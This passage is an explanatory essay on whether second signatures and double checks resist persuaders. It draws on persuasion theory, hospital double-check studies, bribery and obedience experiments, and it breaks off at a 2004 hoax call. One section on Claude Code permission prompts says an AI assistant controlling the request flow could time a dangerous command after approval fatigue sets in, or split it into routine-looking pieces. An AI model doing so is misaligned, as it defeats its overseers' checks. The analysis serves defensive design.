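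The sponsor can't raise the approval rate above 0.6, because at least half of the approved proposals must be sound and only 30 in every 100 are. In general, if the prior probability that a proposal is sound is below the approver's threshold, the maximum approval rate is the prior divided by the threshold. At that rate, the approver does no better than by refusing everything, since the losses from approving 30 unsound proposals offset the gains from approving 30 sound ones.

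A prior of 0.3 suits a contested proposal, such as a risky acquisition, better than an invoice. Most invoices are genuine, so an approver may start above the threshold and approve by default, in which case the sponsor does best to provide no evidence. Someone who can make an unusual payment look routine may not need to argue for it.

Suppose a second approver, also with a threshold of 0.5, has to agree and sees the same evidence, which makes that evidence a public signal. A pass convinces both approvers and a fail convinces neither, so the probability of approval stays at 0.6. It would be the same with ten approvers, because their decisions would have a correlation of 1.

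A second approver with a threshold of 0.75 does reduce false approvals, though this stricter approver would have the same effect alone. The sponsor now has to choose an investigation in which a proposal that passes is at least 75% likely to be sound, so only 10 unsound proposals can pass alongside the 30 sound ones. The approval rate falls to 0.3/0.75 = 0.4, and false approvals fall by two-thirds. All the sound proposals still pass, because the sponsor benefits from choosing an investigation that they pass.

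An approver with a threshold of 0.75 treats a false approval as three times as bad as a false rejection. An institution can encourage this by holding one approver responsible for losses but not for delays or lost business. Against a sponsor who selects evidence openly, one such approver gives more protection than several added approvers who all want the deal to close.

Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, prove a more general version. When everyone must agree, and a proposal that is good for one approver is good for all, the sponsor does exactly as well as against the most demanding approver alone. In their model, extra approvers never help the sponsor, but they may not hinder them either. The result is the same whether the approvers decide together or one after another, in any order.

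### Majority rule and private evidence

Private signals, which each approver sees separately, change the result when the institution doesn't require unanimity. If three approvers each have a threshold of 0.5 and any two can approve a proposal, the ceiling with public signals is still 0.6. With private signals, the sponsor can show all three a pass when the proposal is sound. When it is unsound, the sponsor sometimes shows a pass to two of them, chosen at random, and a fail to the third.

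Each approver will trust a pass as long as no more than three-sevenths of unsound proposals produce one for that approver. The sponsor can therefore give the three approvers an average of 3 × 3/7 = 9/7 passes per unsound proposal. Since a majority needs only two passes, 9/14 of unsound proposals get through, and total approval is 0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 0.75. This majority of three therefore protects less well than a single approver, with whom total approval is 0.6. Under unanimity every approver needs a pass, so at most three-sevenths of unsound proposals get through and total approval stays at 0.6.

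A bigger committee doesn't help. If any three of five members can approve, the ceiling rises to 0.8. Requiring four of the five lowers it to 0.675.

These figures assume that each approver judges only on their own evidence, as Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019) also assume in *Persuading Voters*. Bardhi and Guo show that more sophisticated approvers can be easier to persuade. On a committee of three that decides by majority, an approver might reason that their own vote matters only if the other two disagree. Knowing this, the sponsor recommends approval to all three almost every time, whether or not the proposal is sound. Rarely, and far more often for sound proposals than for unsound ones, the sponsor recommends it to only two. An approver who receives a recommendation then reasons that the other two will disagree only if one of them did not receive one, in which case the proposal is probably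 sound. Approvers who receive a recommendation therefore vote yes, and the sponsor can bring approval as close to certain as they like. This works under any rule short of unanimity, provided that the sponsor can freely tailor the recommendations. Probably few real approvers reason like this, but the result shows that strategic thinking does not make up for not seeing the evidence.

Comparing evidence before the vote is a much simpler defence. In the scheme that reaches 0.75, a sound proposal never produces a fail, so a single fail proves that the proposal is unsound. If the three approvers shared their results, they would refuse every unsound proposal. A sponsor who expected this would have to return to public signals and a ceiling of 0.6. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020), in *Public Bayesian Persuasion*, point out that people often share what they are told. But Bardhi and Guo note that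 a round of discussion can leave everyone voting on their private evidence as before, so an institution shouldn't rely on approvers sharing evidence unprompted. Requiring each approver to enter whatever the sponsor sent them in a single shared file would be safer.

### Approvers with different concerns

Approvers may care about different things, which can help or hurt the persuader. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, give an example with three voters and majority rule. Suppose three division heads are voting on a reorganisation that will benefit one division by 1.1 and harm each of the others by 1. If nobody knows which division will gain, all three vote against it, since each expects to lose 0.3. If they learned which division would gain, the other two would vote it down.

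The sponsor instead commissions a truthful public study that names one division that will not gain. The other two heads now think they have an even chance of winning, expect to gain 0.05 each, and vote yes. The reorganisation always passes, although all three heads expected to lose by it at the start. Under unanimity, the head of the named division would have vetoed the plan.

Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, a sponsor who controls the evidence never leaves a majority better off than if they had voted without any. Under unanimity, the sponsor's evidence leaves nobody worse off. If the voters would agree once they knew the truth, and also rank the possible situations in the same order, each does at least as well under unanimity as under any weaker rule, because a sponsor who needs more votes has to provide better evidence. Voters whose interests conflict may prefer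 a weaker rule, because unanimity can block proposals that many would want.

Approvers with different concerns protect the institution better when each gets evidence about their own concern. Suppose one approver cares only whether a supplier is reliable and another only whether its product is safe. The two questions are unrelated, each has a 30% chance of a good answer, and each approver agrees if they think a good answer is at least 50% likely. If the sponsor has each question investigated separately, it can get each approver to agree 60% of the time, and both to agree 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6).

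If the sponsor may present one overall score instead, the chance of approval goes back up to 0.6. The 51% of proposals that are good on at least one count all pass, as do another 9% that are bad on both. Each approver knows that a proposal with a pass has a 50% chance of being good on their own count, and so approves it. Only 15% of the approved proposals are good on both counts, compared with 25% under separate investigations. This is consistent with Bardhi and Guo's finding that sponsors do at least as well with comprehensive evidence as with targeted evidence, while the most demanding approver does at least as well with targeted evidence. An institution that divides responsibilities among specialists should therefore be wary of a single summary or risk score.

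### Winning one approver to win the rest

In the models so far, approvers can study evidence without spending time or effort. Caillaud and Tirole (2007), in *Consensus Building*, consider a group whose members can't. The sponsor can then use what they call a persuasion cascade, giving the evidence to a well-chosen member whose support will sway the others.

Suppose a project gives each approver either a gain of 1 or a loss of 1, and the effort of reading the file counts as a loss of 0.2. An approver who puts the chance of a gain below 0.2 refuses without reading, because a gain is too unlikely to justify the effort. One who puts it above 0.8 approves without reading. Those in between will read the file if they get it. Now suppose there are two approvers, and any project that benefits the second also benefits the first. The first puts the chance of a gain at 0.3 and the second puts it at 0.18,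 so the second would always refuse if deciding alone.

The sponsor gives the file to the first approver, who finds a benefit 30% of the time and approves only in those cases. For the second approver, that approval raises the chance of a benefit from 0.18 to 0.18/0.3 = 0.6. This is above 0.5, so the second approver signs without reading. The project passes 30% of the time, even though the second approver was firmly opposed at the start.

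Caillaud and Tirole show that a sponsor can't win over a sceptical approver by first getting the signature of an enthusiast who would have signed without reading, because that signature carries no information. The sponsor wants a moderate whom the sceptic respects to sign first. Even then, the first signature won't persuade the sceptic if the two approvers' interests are unrelated, because what is good for one is no guide to what is good for the other.

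Adding an approver can even make approval more likely. Suppose half the staff will read a file and find it beneficial 40% of the time, while the other half refuse to read but will follow a colleague who has read and approved. One randomly chosen approver says yes with probability 0.2. Two who must both agree say yes with probability 0.3, because a pair is more likely to include someone willing to read. In Bardhi and Guo's model, adding approvers never helps the sponsor, and they attribute the difference to the cost of reading.

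The second approver in these examples has good reason to follow the first, who has examined the file, because in the model an examination reveals the truth. Following becomes risky when the first approver can be wrong. If a persuader fools the first with probability 0.2 and the second always follows, the risk stays at 0.2 instead of falling to the 0.04 that two independent checks would give. Hiding the first signature may not prevent this, because a second approver who knows that both must agree can reason that their own signature matters only if the first has signed. It would help more to ask the second approver a question that nobody could answer without reading the file.

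### A persuader who can lie

All these results depend on what the persuader is allowed to do. Kamenica and Gentzkow call it a key assumption that the sponsor cannot distort or conceal a result after seeing it. The assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because Kamenica (2019) explains that the outcome is the same if the sponsor publicly chooses how much to find out and then decides which verifiable findings to reveal. These conditions fit a company that commissions an audit from a known firm under published terms fairly well, but they don't fit a fraudster with a forged contract.

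When the persuader can lie, the result depends on what the approvers believe. If they know that the persuader would report a pass whatever happened, they will ignore the report and refuse. If they think that the investigation reveals the truth, but the persuader makes up the results, they will sign every proposal, and the probability of approval rises from 0.6 to 1. A stricter threshold doesn't help in this second case, because an approver who takes a pass as proof will sign even with a threshold of 0.99. In experiments, people's suspicions barely tracked how much their partner had invented, which suggests that approvers will often be closer to the trusting case than to the perfect reasoner in the theory.

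Li and Xu (2026), in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, allow the persuader to make false reports. They find that with several approvers, the persuader still has to convince only the one least likely to accept. But the persuader in their model loses money if a bad project goes ahead, which gives the reports some credibility. The result may apply to a chief executive seeking the board's approval for a plan, but hardly to someone who will take the money and disappear.

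The theory also suggests requiring a more informative test instead of adding approvers. In the original example, replacing the sponsor's investigation with one that reveals the truth would reduce the probability of approval from 0.6 to 0.3 and eliminate false approvals. Alonso and Câmara doubt that voters would keep a promise to reject anything without a fully informative test, because a majority who saw a fairly convincing result would want to approve after all. An institution can do better by writing the required test into its procedures before any request arrives and giving approvers no authority to accept a substitute. Perfect tests are rare, but the sponsor's chosen test leaves the approver no better off than refusing everything, so even an imperfect test is an improvement if it sometimes gives the approver a clear reason to say yes.

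In *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, Akkar (2025) models a committee whose members can investigate for themselves, and proves that no voting rule does better than letting the most demanding member decide alone. In the model, a lobbyist provides public evidence, then each member can pay to learn more before they all vote at once. The members agree that good policies should pass and bad ones should not, but some need more convincing. When the most demanding member decides alone, the lobbyist has to supply so much evidence that the member has no reason to look for more, and good policies always pass.

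This theorem does not justify abolishing dual authorisation. In Akkar's model, the lobbyist cannot falsify the evidence, and the institution has to know who its most demanding member is. If a persuader can lie, and the lie works on one approver in five, a lone decision-maker fails 20% of the time. Adding a second approver who checks an independent source reduces that to 4%.

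## How well second signatures and double checks work in practice

A second approver cuts the risk from 20% to 4% only if they actually check, and only if they rely on something that the first approver's mistake has not already affected. Researchers have measured how often people do this, mostly in hospitals and recently among programmers who supervise AI agents. Nearly all the evidence concerns honest mistakes, though a few laboratory experiments concern bribes. None of the studies tested an outside persuader against two approvers who had nothing to gain by agreeing, so applying these results to persuasion requires some inference.

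### How institutions build the rule

Nuclear forces use dual authorisation for handling weapons as well as launching them. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes a two-man rule as routine in handling nuclear weapons and adds that Russia's guard forces use three. Under the US rule, each person must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step. In a missile launch centre, the key switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both. This makes it very hard to act alone, but the officers are asked only to confirm that an order is genuine, not to judge whether it is wise.

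When a bank has one employee enter a payment and another release it, software prevents one person from doing both. Depending on the bank, the second employee may only have to look over the completed order, or may have to retype the amount and account number from the customer's instruction so that the system can compare the two entries.

Hospitals ask two nurses to verify a dose before a patient receives it. Some require this for every medicine and others only for risky ones such as opioids and chemotherapy. Both nurses then sign, on paper or by logging in. Usually nothing physically stops one nurse from giving the drug and getting the second signature afterwards.

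All these arrangements leave two names on a record, but the record may not show whether the second person solved the problem independently or confirmed the first person's answer. Suppose a 12 kg child needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram. If one nurse holds up a syringe and says "180 milligrams, can you check?", the other already knows what answer to expect. Researchers call this a primed check. In an independent check, the second nurse calculates the dose from the prescription and the child's weight without hearing the first nurse's answer, and then the two compare results.

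An independent check catches slips in the work, but not an error in a source that both people use. For example, two nurses who calculate a child's dose separately may both use a weight that the hospital recorded wrongly. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) makes a similar distinction between failures that spread from one component to another and failures that an outside cause produces in both. Keeping the nurses' calculations separate addresses only failures that spread.

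### What two nurses catch

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) reviewed the research on whether double-checking reduces errors in giving medicines. They found 13 studies and rated only three as good. Five of the 13 relied at least partly on staff to report errors, a method that misses many of them.

The largest trial covered 129,234 doses over 46 weeks in an Australian geriatric unit. The recorded error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses when two nurses checked and 2.98 when one did, a reduction of 29%. However, errors became rarer in every ward as the trial went on, perhaps because the nurses knew about the study. Another trial followed 5,238 insulin injections. Double-checking seemed to help, but the difference could have been due to chance once the researchers accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections.

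A smaller trial gives better evidence on detection because the researchers planted the errors. They had 43 pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient and introduced both a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Among pairs whose drug required a double check, 33% noticed the wrong dose, compared with 9% of pairs whose drug did not. For the wrong drug, the figures were 100% and 54%. The groups handled different drugs, insulin and a sedative, which may explain some of the gap. Every nurse in the double-check group carried out the check as instructed, yet two-thirds of the pairs missed the wrong dose. Nurses caught each error more often in independent checks than in primed ones.

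Observers at a Finnish hospital watched nurses give 1,058 doses and found that the odds of an error were less than half as high when two nurses had checked. The researchers did not assign the checks at random, so other differences between the doses may have contributed. Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that double-checking reduces errors or harm. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed that good studies were scarce but didn't want hospitals to abandon the practice. That is reasonable, since most of the studies did not establish whether the checks were independent. They may tell us more about how hospitals carry out the rule than about how well it could work.

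In a study summarised by Patient Safety Solutions, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers follow 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, and the nurses completed one for 94% of them. But only 36 of the checks, about 1%, were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse had told the other something that could influence the result.

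Where policy required a double check, doing one made no detectable difference to errors. The odds of an error were 0.89 times those with a single check, with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.21. Almost all the double checks were primed, so the study doesn't show how well independent ones work. It does show that a hospital can have excellent nominal compliance with a double-check policy and benefit very little from it.

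Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports that nurses double-checked about a quarter of the doses for which policy did not require it, and that these checks were associated with fewer and less serious errors. A nurse who chooses to ask for a check probably has a particular doubt, so the colleague knows where to look. Another possible explanation is that more careful nurses ask for more checks. If the first explanation is right, an institution could get some of the benefit by asking the first approver to name the part of a request they are least sure about. An honest approver would give a useful answer, but a persuader who had already won them over might influence it.

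Two people can carry out a double check and still miss an error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without noticing the error. Time pressure in an emergency no doubt made this worse, but calmer conditions don't guarantee a thorough check either. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise for hospital staff, participants performed a median of one of the seven items on the double check.

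People may skip the hardest parts of a double check. In one children's hospital that Koyama and colleagues include, nurses followed the double-checking policy at least 90% of the time for 11 of 15 steps, but only 30% of the time for calculating the dose. Recalculating a dose takes more effort than reading a label aloud to a colleague, and it could imply that the colleague got it wrong. A payment approver faces a similar choice between checking that the form is complete and finding out whether the supplier exists.

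### When two officials must agree to a bribe

An approver who takes a bribe knows that the request is bad, unlike one who makes a mistake. Requiring a second official should help, since an honest partner can refuse. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants in Munich.

In the experiment, a briber could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could then spend 4 units on a favour that earned the briber 16 and cost outsiders 24. The outsiders were either other participants or the charity Doctors Without Borders. The instructions used neutral words and never mentioned bribery. Participants stayed in the same groups for ten rounds.

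Adding a second official with the power to veto a corrupt deal made corruption more common. Officials acting alone completed the deal 25% of the time. When two officials had to agree, the rate was 47% if each received the whole bribe and 42% if they split it.

The reason seems to be how the pairs reached a decision. The two officials first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. Any remaining disagreement blocked the deal, so an official who opposed it could stop it by not changing their mind.

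Many of the officials changed their minds. When they disagreed at first about doing the favour, the corrupt deal still went through 73% of the time if each received the whole bribe, and 53% of the time if they split it. Officials argued for a strategy that would earn them more money in 56% of the 132 statements in their messages, and mentioned the harm to others in 12%.

In the first, separate choices in Schikora's study, both officials supported the deal in 24% of cases with whole bribes and 22% with split ones. Based on those choices alone, a second official would have made little difference in either direction. This comparison is rough, because what officials said in earlier rounds could affect their later choices. Almost all the extra corruption came from pairs that started with one official opposed and ended with both in favour.

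The experiment involved only 28 pairs of officials, each unit was worth five cents, and nobody risked prison. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) applied the four-eyes principle to the people paying the bribe and found that it made no difference when the game was played once, but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The safer lesson from Schikora is that a veto protects an institution only while its holder is willing to use it, and that a colleague can talk the holder out of it in a minute. The experiment doesn't establish that a second signature generally encourages corruption.

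### Guards who rely on each other

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces much of the argument.

Sagan describes three ways extra protection can backfire. First, an added component can bring down the whole system, as when one jet engine explodes and destroys the others. Similarly, an added guard could be working for the attackers. Second, people who know they have backup may make less effort, which Sagan calls social shirking. Third, an organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks.

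Sagan's example of that last danger is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster joint failed in the cold. The joint had a primary seal and a backup. On the night before the launch, four senior managers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster, initially supported a delay but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them about the backup seal. Other writers blame pressure to launch or the way NASA had come to define acceptable risk. Still, Sagan's account shows how people can use a second safeguard as an argument for relaxing the first. A persuader can use the same argument on any approver by pointing out that somebody else will check the payment later.

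Shirking can happen even when both people are trying to do their jobs. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The second pilot was supposed to confirm the identification independently. Carroll (2004) recounts in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, a reply to Sagan, that this pilot could not get a clear view and said only that there were two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

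How much shirking matters depends on how quickly each person's effort drops as others join. In Sagan's example, a lone guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each added guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn replied that Sagan had assumed these numbers, and that a milder assumption reverses the conclusion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under Sagan's assumption and two of Bunn's.

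| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% of their effectiveness | Each loses 5% of their effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The same arithmetic applies to approvers when any one of them can block a request. A second approver helps in every column, but a fifth helps only if people stay almost as careful. Sagan's version is probably too pessimistic, because in it six guards do nothing, and Bunn notes that many facilities around the world use large guard forces. Nobody has published the real figures for guards, and for approvers they probably vary between offices.

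In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms. The results supported Sagan's claim that insiders are a danger. Shirking made that danger worse, but overconfidence alone did not make security backfire. The simulation helps work out what Sagan's assumptions imply, but it can't show how much real guards shirk.

Bunn's more practical suggestion is to test how well guard forces of different sizes perform. American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks that could show this. However, guards know when an exercise is happening, so they are unlikely to shirk as they might on an ordinary night. An office can test its approvers more realistically by putting a test request in the normal queue without telling them which one it is.

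Good design can also reduce shirking. Bunn notes that a larger force has enough people to apply a two-man rule to critical tasks, which limits what one traitor can do. The equivalent for approvers is to give each one a question that nobody else will answer. If each F-15 pilot had been required to report the markings they could see, "two helicopters" would not have passed as a confirmation. A second bank employee who must record which number they called and who answered can't easily assume that the first employee has done the check.

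### What volume does to checking

Lloyd Dumas, who studies human error in dangerous technologies, lists boredom, habit and routine among the causes of unreliability in nuclear forces. The best recent measurements of the effects of routine come from AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally prompted its user for approval before it changed a file or ran a command, which amounts to dual authorisation.

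Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users were approving 93% of requests when Anthropic introduced an automated alternative in March 2026, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97% by August.

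A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe and a perfect reviewer would have approved those too. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

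Anthropic published the figures to promote its automated check, and the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. People guarding their own systems might do better. But the company reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

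These figures suggest that each approver's workload can matter more than the number of approvers per request. Two independent reviewers who each catch 5% of dangerous commands will together catch just under 10%, fewer than one reviewer who catches 17%. An institution that requires twice as many signatures without hiring anyone doubles each approver's reading and could end up less safe. A persuader who controls the flow of requests, as an AI assistant might, can also wait until an approver has seen fifty harmless requests before submitting a dangerous one.

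The experiment also provides a rare measurement of how much the failures of two different checks overlap. The automated check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands and missed 116. Human testers caught 15% of the commands it blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught six, which would raise the detection rate from 89.0% for the automated check alone to 89.6% for both together.

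People examine some requests more closely than others. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. This suggests that people engage more when a question is infrequent and concerns something they care about. It doesn't mean that they spotted 39% of dangerous plans, because a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach. An institution could therefore let routine, reversible actions through under fixed rules and ask approvers to review only the rest. Even while promoting automation, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A persuader could get around such rules by splitting a large request into small ones that each look routine, so the rules would need to count related requests together.

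### From errors and bribes to persuasion

Most of this evidence concerns error and bribery, and the failures it documents are a better guide to how checks handle persuasion than the successes are. A second nurse who signs without looking will miss a wrong dose whether it came from a colleague's miscalculation or from a persuader. But a persuader, unlike a miscalculation, can prepare for the check, so the 29% reduction in the Australian trial, even if real, is a poor guide to how many persuaders a second signature would stop.

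Approvers may well examine a $20 million payment to a new supplier more carefully than these studies suggest. Nurses give thousands of doses and programmers approve hundreds of commands, but such a payment is unusual enough to get people's attention. Even so, careful reading won't expose a good forgery, so approvers would still need to check the payment against a source that the persuader doesn't control.

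Bribery is also an imperfect comparison. Schikora's officials earned money by agreeing, whereas an approver who falls for a false story usually gains nothing, which should make it easier to refuse. But deterrents against bribery don't work on someone who doesn't know that anything is wrong. The way disagreement ended probably does carry over, because the official who wanted the deal had already accepted it and argued for it sincerely, much as a colleague convinced by a persuader would.

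Approvers also need to talk to each other to discover that a persuader has told them different things. An institution can allow this and still keep most of the benefit of independent judgment by having each approver record a decision and the reasons for it before they discuss the case and compare evidence. If someone later wants to change a refusal to an approval, the rules can require them to write down which new fact changed their mind and where it came from, and a colleague's confidence would not count as a new fact.

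## When approvers refuse: rank, company and dissent

Schikora's officials often gave up a veto after a minute of messages from an equal. Approvers may also have to refuse a superior, or a stranger who sounds like one. Psychologists have staged such situations since the 1950s. Their experiments are closer to persuasion than the studies of dosing errors are, because in most of them someone deliberately presses people to do something they have good reason to refuse.

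### A doctor nobody had met

In the 1960s the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had a man calling himself Dr Smith telephone 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 mg of a drug called Astroten, although the label listed 10 mg as the maximum daily dose. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. The pills were placebos, and a hidden observer stepped in before any patient received one.

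According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give a dose that a Dr Smith had ordered by telephone, and only one nurse asked who he was. Hospital rules did not allow telephone orders for medicine, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the dose was above the maximum on the label. A nurse could have refused on any of these grounds without making a medical judgement.

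When the researchers interviewed the nurses soon afterwards, about half of the 21 said they had not noticed the overdose. The rest had assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The two groups need different remedies, because a form that makes the nurse write the maximum dose next to the ordered one would help nurses who never looked at the label, but not those who looked and deferred to the doctor.

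The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when a nurse refused. Dr Smith was therefore asking them to break a rule that real doctors regularly broke. A bank's call-back rule gives about as little protection if senior staff routinely waive it, because a persuader then only has to sound like one of them.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got a different result in 1977. Their caller used the name of a real physician the nurses knew and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug they also knew. The nurses were free to consult colleagues. Only two of the 18 prepared to give the dose.

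Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so their result doesn't show that colleagues caused the fall in compliance. The doctor's familiar name probably doesn't explain it, because if anything it should have made the order more believable. The experiment can't separate the effects of the other two changes, the familiar drug and the chance to consult. A nurse who knows what too much Valium does already has a reason to refuse, and asking a colleague may give her one. Nurses may also have become readier to challenge doctors in the eleven years since the earlier experiment.

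### Colleagues in the same room

Other experiments show that people may follow a wrong order even with colleagues nearby. In Delaloye, Tobler and colleagues' *Errors During Resuscitation* (2017), 48 hospital teams treated a simulated infant with a dangerously fast heartbeat. Partway through, an actor playing a senior physician came in and told them to give a heart drug at the wrong dose and in the wrong way. Half the teams followed the order.

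Teams were more likely to follow the instruction if they challenged it weakly or if the actor behaved more hierarchically. The rate also differed between hospitals. The researchers didn't assign the actor's manner at random, so it may not have caused the difference. Still, each team had several trained people in the room, any of whom could have objected. They had less time than Rank and Jacobson's nurses and, unlike them, had a senior doctor standing beside them.

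Telling everyone to speak freely may not help much. In *Challenging authority during a life-threatening crisis* (Sydor, Bould and Naik, 2013), a supervisor ordered trainee anaesthetists to transfuse blood into a simulated patient who had refused it on religious grounds. Most complied, and most also failed to question the order when the researchers had set up the team without a hierarchy, perhaps because the exercise didn't change who would assess them afterwards.

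More specific training seems to work better. *Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) found that residents who were taught specific ways to challenge a supervisor did better in a simulated emergency than residents with only general teamwork training. The choice of words matters because people often protest so mildly that a superior can ignore them. In *Facing hierarchy*, a study of eight obstetrics residents whose supervisor made a dangerous decision, some responded only by reporting the clinical facts.

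For this reason, Violato, Witschen and colleagues counted only direct challenges in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (2021). Their students assisted an actor playing a senior anaesthetist who kept failing to get a breathing tube into a mannequin. According to Simply Psychology, 38 of the 59 students challenged the doctor directly. All of them had practised how to speak up in a class about two weeks earlier. Some had also written beforehand about the harm silence could do and how they would prevent it, but this made no significant difference.

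A bank could give its clerks a sentence to use, such as "I can't release this until I have rung the number on file." If a clerk only says that the supplier is new, the persuader can explain why that is fine. The prepared sentence gives the persuader nothing to explain away, and the clerk can say it without accusing anyone of lying.

Asking staff whether they would refuse gives a poor estimate of how many will. Hofling's team described the Astroten call to 33 other nurses and student nurses, and 31 said they would not give the drug. Schwappach and Gehring's *Silence That Can Be Dangerous* (2014) surveyed 1,013 cancer nurses and doctors, and between 74% and 96% said they would speak up to a supervisor who failed to check a prescription, depending on the details of the situation. Neither group faced a real superior when answering. The people Hofling's team questioned also worked in different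 hospitals from the nurses who received the call, so the size of the gap between what staff say and what they do is uncertain.

Beliefs about responsibility may matter more than character. *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders* (Krackow and Blass, 1995) asked nurses to recall an inappropriate order that they had carried out or refused. The two groups did not differ significantly in background or in the circumstances of the order, but they did differ in whom they held responsible for the possible harm. Nurses who obeyed had a motive to blame the doctor afterwards, so the belief may have followed the act. But Dr Smith's promise to sign later let nurses hold him responsible before they acted, so approvers should treat "I'll take responsibility" as a reason for more care.

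### Milgram's experiments with a second voice

The psychologist Stanley Milgram tested more directly how other people's behaviour affects obedience. In his experiments of 1961 and 1962, an experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In the version usually taken as the baseline, 25 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

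Milgram ran 23 versions of his obedience experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 in which obeying meant continuing to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants in those versions, 43.6% obeyed. The table shows the versions most relevant to approval.

| What changed | Participants | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: one experimenter, learner heard through a wall | 40 | 25 (63%) |
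| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant to obey | 40 | 29 (73%) |
| A fellow teacher gives the shocks while the participant reads the questions | 40 | 37 (93%) |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| The experimenter leaves but can be reached by telephone | 40 | 9 (23%) |
| The participant chooses the shock level without orders | 40 | 1 (3%) |

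Peers who refused had a much larger effect than peers who urged obedience. The experimenter was already pressing the participant to continue, so peers who urged the same thing added little. When two peers refused, the participant saw that refusing was possible and that nothing terrible followed. An approver who refuses openly can show this to wavering colleagues, which is an argument for letting approvers see earlier refusals even if they don't see earlier approvals.

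Disagreement between the two experimenters also protected the learner. A participant who wanted to obey authority could no longer tell which order to follow, and stopping was the easier choice. The figure comes from the second part of that version, because the first part ended at 150 volts for everyone. In another version, one of the two experimenters took the learner's place, and 13 of 20 participants still went to 450 volts. A second experimenter seems to protect the learner only while still acting as an authority.

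In the version of Milgram's experiment in which a fellow teacher gave the shocks, 37 of 40 people kept doing their part. This is the most worrying version for an institution, because separation of duties divides work in a similar way. The division is supposed to protect a decision, but it also lets everyone feel that somebody else is doing the harm. A clerk may feel responsible only for entering a payment, and the person who releases it only for releasing what the clerk entered. Each approver therefore needs to answer for the whole decision.

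Milgram's participants didn't want to give severe shocks, and most would not have done so without being told to. When participants chose the shock level themselves, only one went to the maximum. An approver could apply this by writing down what they would do about a request before reading the requester's recommendation.

Critics have found serious problems with Milgram's data. Each version of the experiment had only 20 or 40 participants, and Milgram often designed new versions as he went. Haslam and colleagues note that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up, and that recordings show the experimenter frequently going beyond the four prompts in his script. Gina Perry and three colleagues reported in 2020 that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse, which suggests that the baseline obedience rate overstates obedience among people who thought they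 were hurting someone.

Comparisons between versions are reliable only if doubt and extra pressure were similar in each, and nobody can now check that properly. The fall from 25 in 40 to 4 in 40 is large enough that the peers' refusal very probably mattered, but the exact percentages are too unreliable to use in a risk model.

### The telephone call to Mount Washington

In April 2004 a man called a McDonald's restaurant in Mount Washington, Kentucky, and claimed to be a police officer. He told an assistant manager that a young employee had stolen from a customer and persuaded her to hold and search the employee in an office. He also said he had the restaurant's manager on another line. The call lasted more than three hours.

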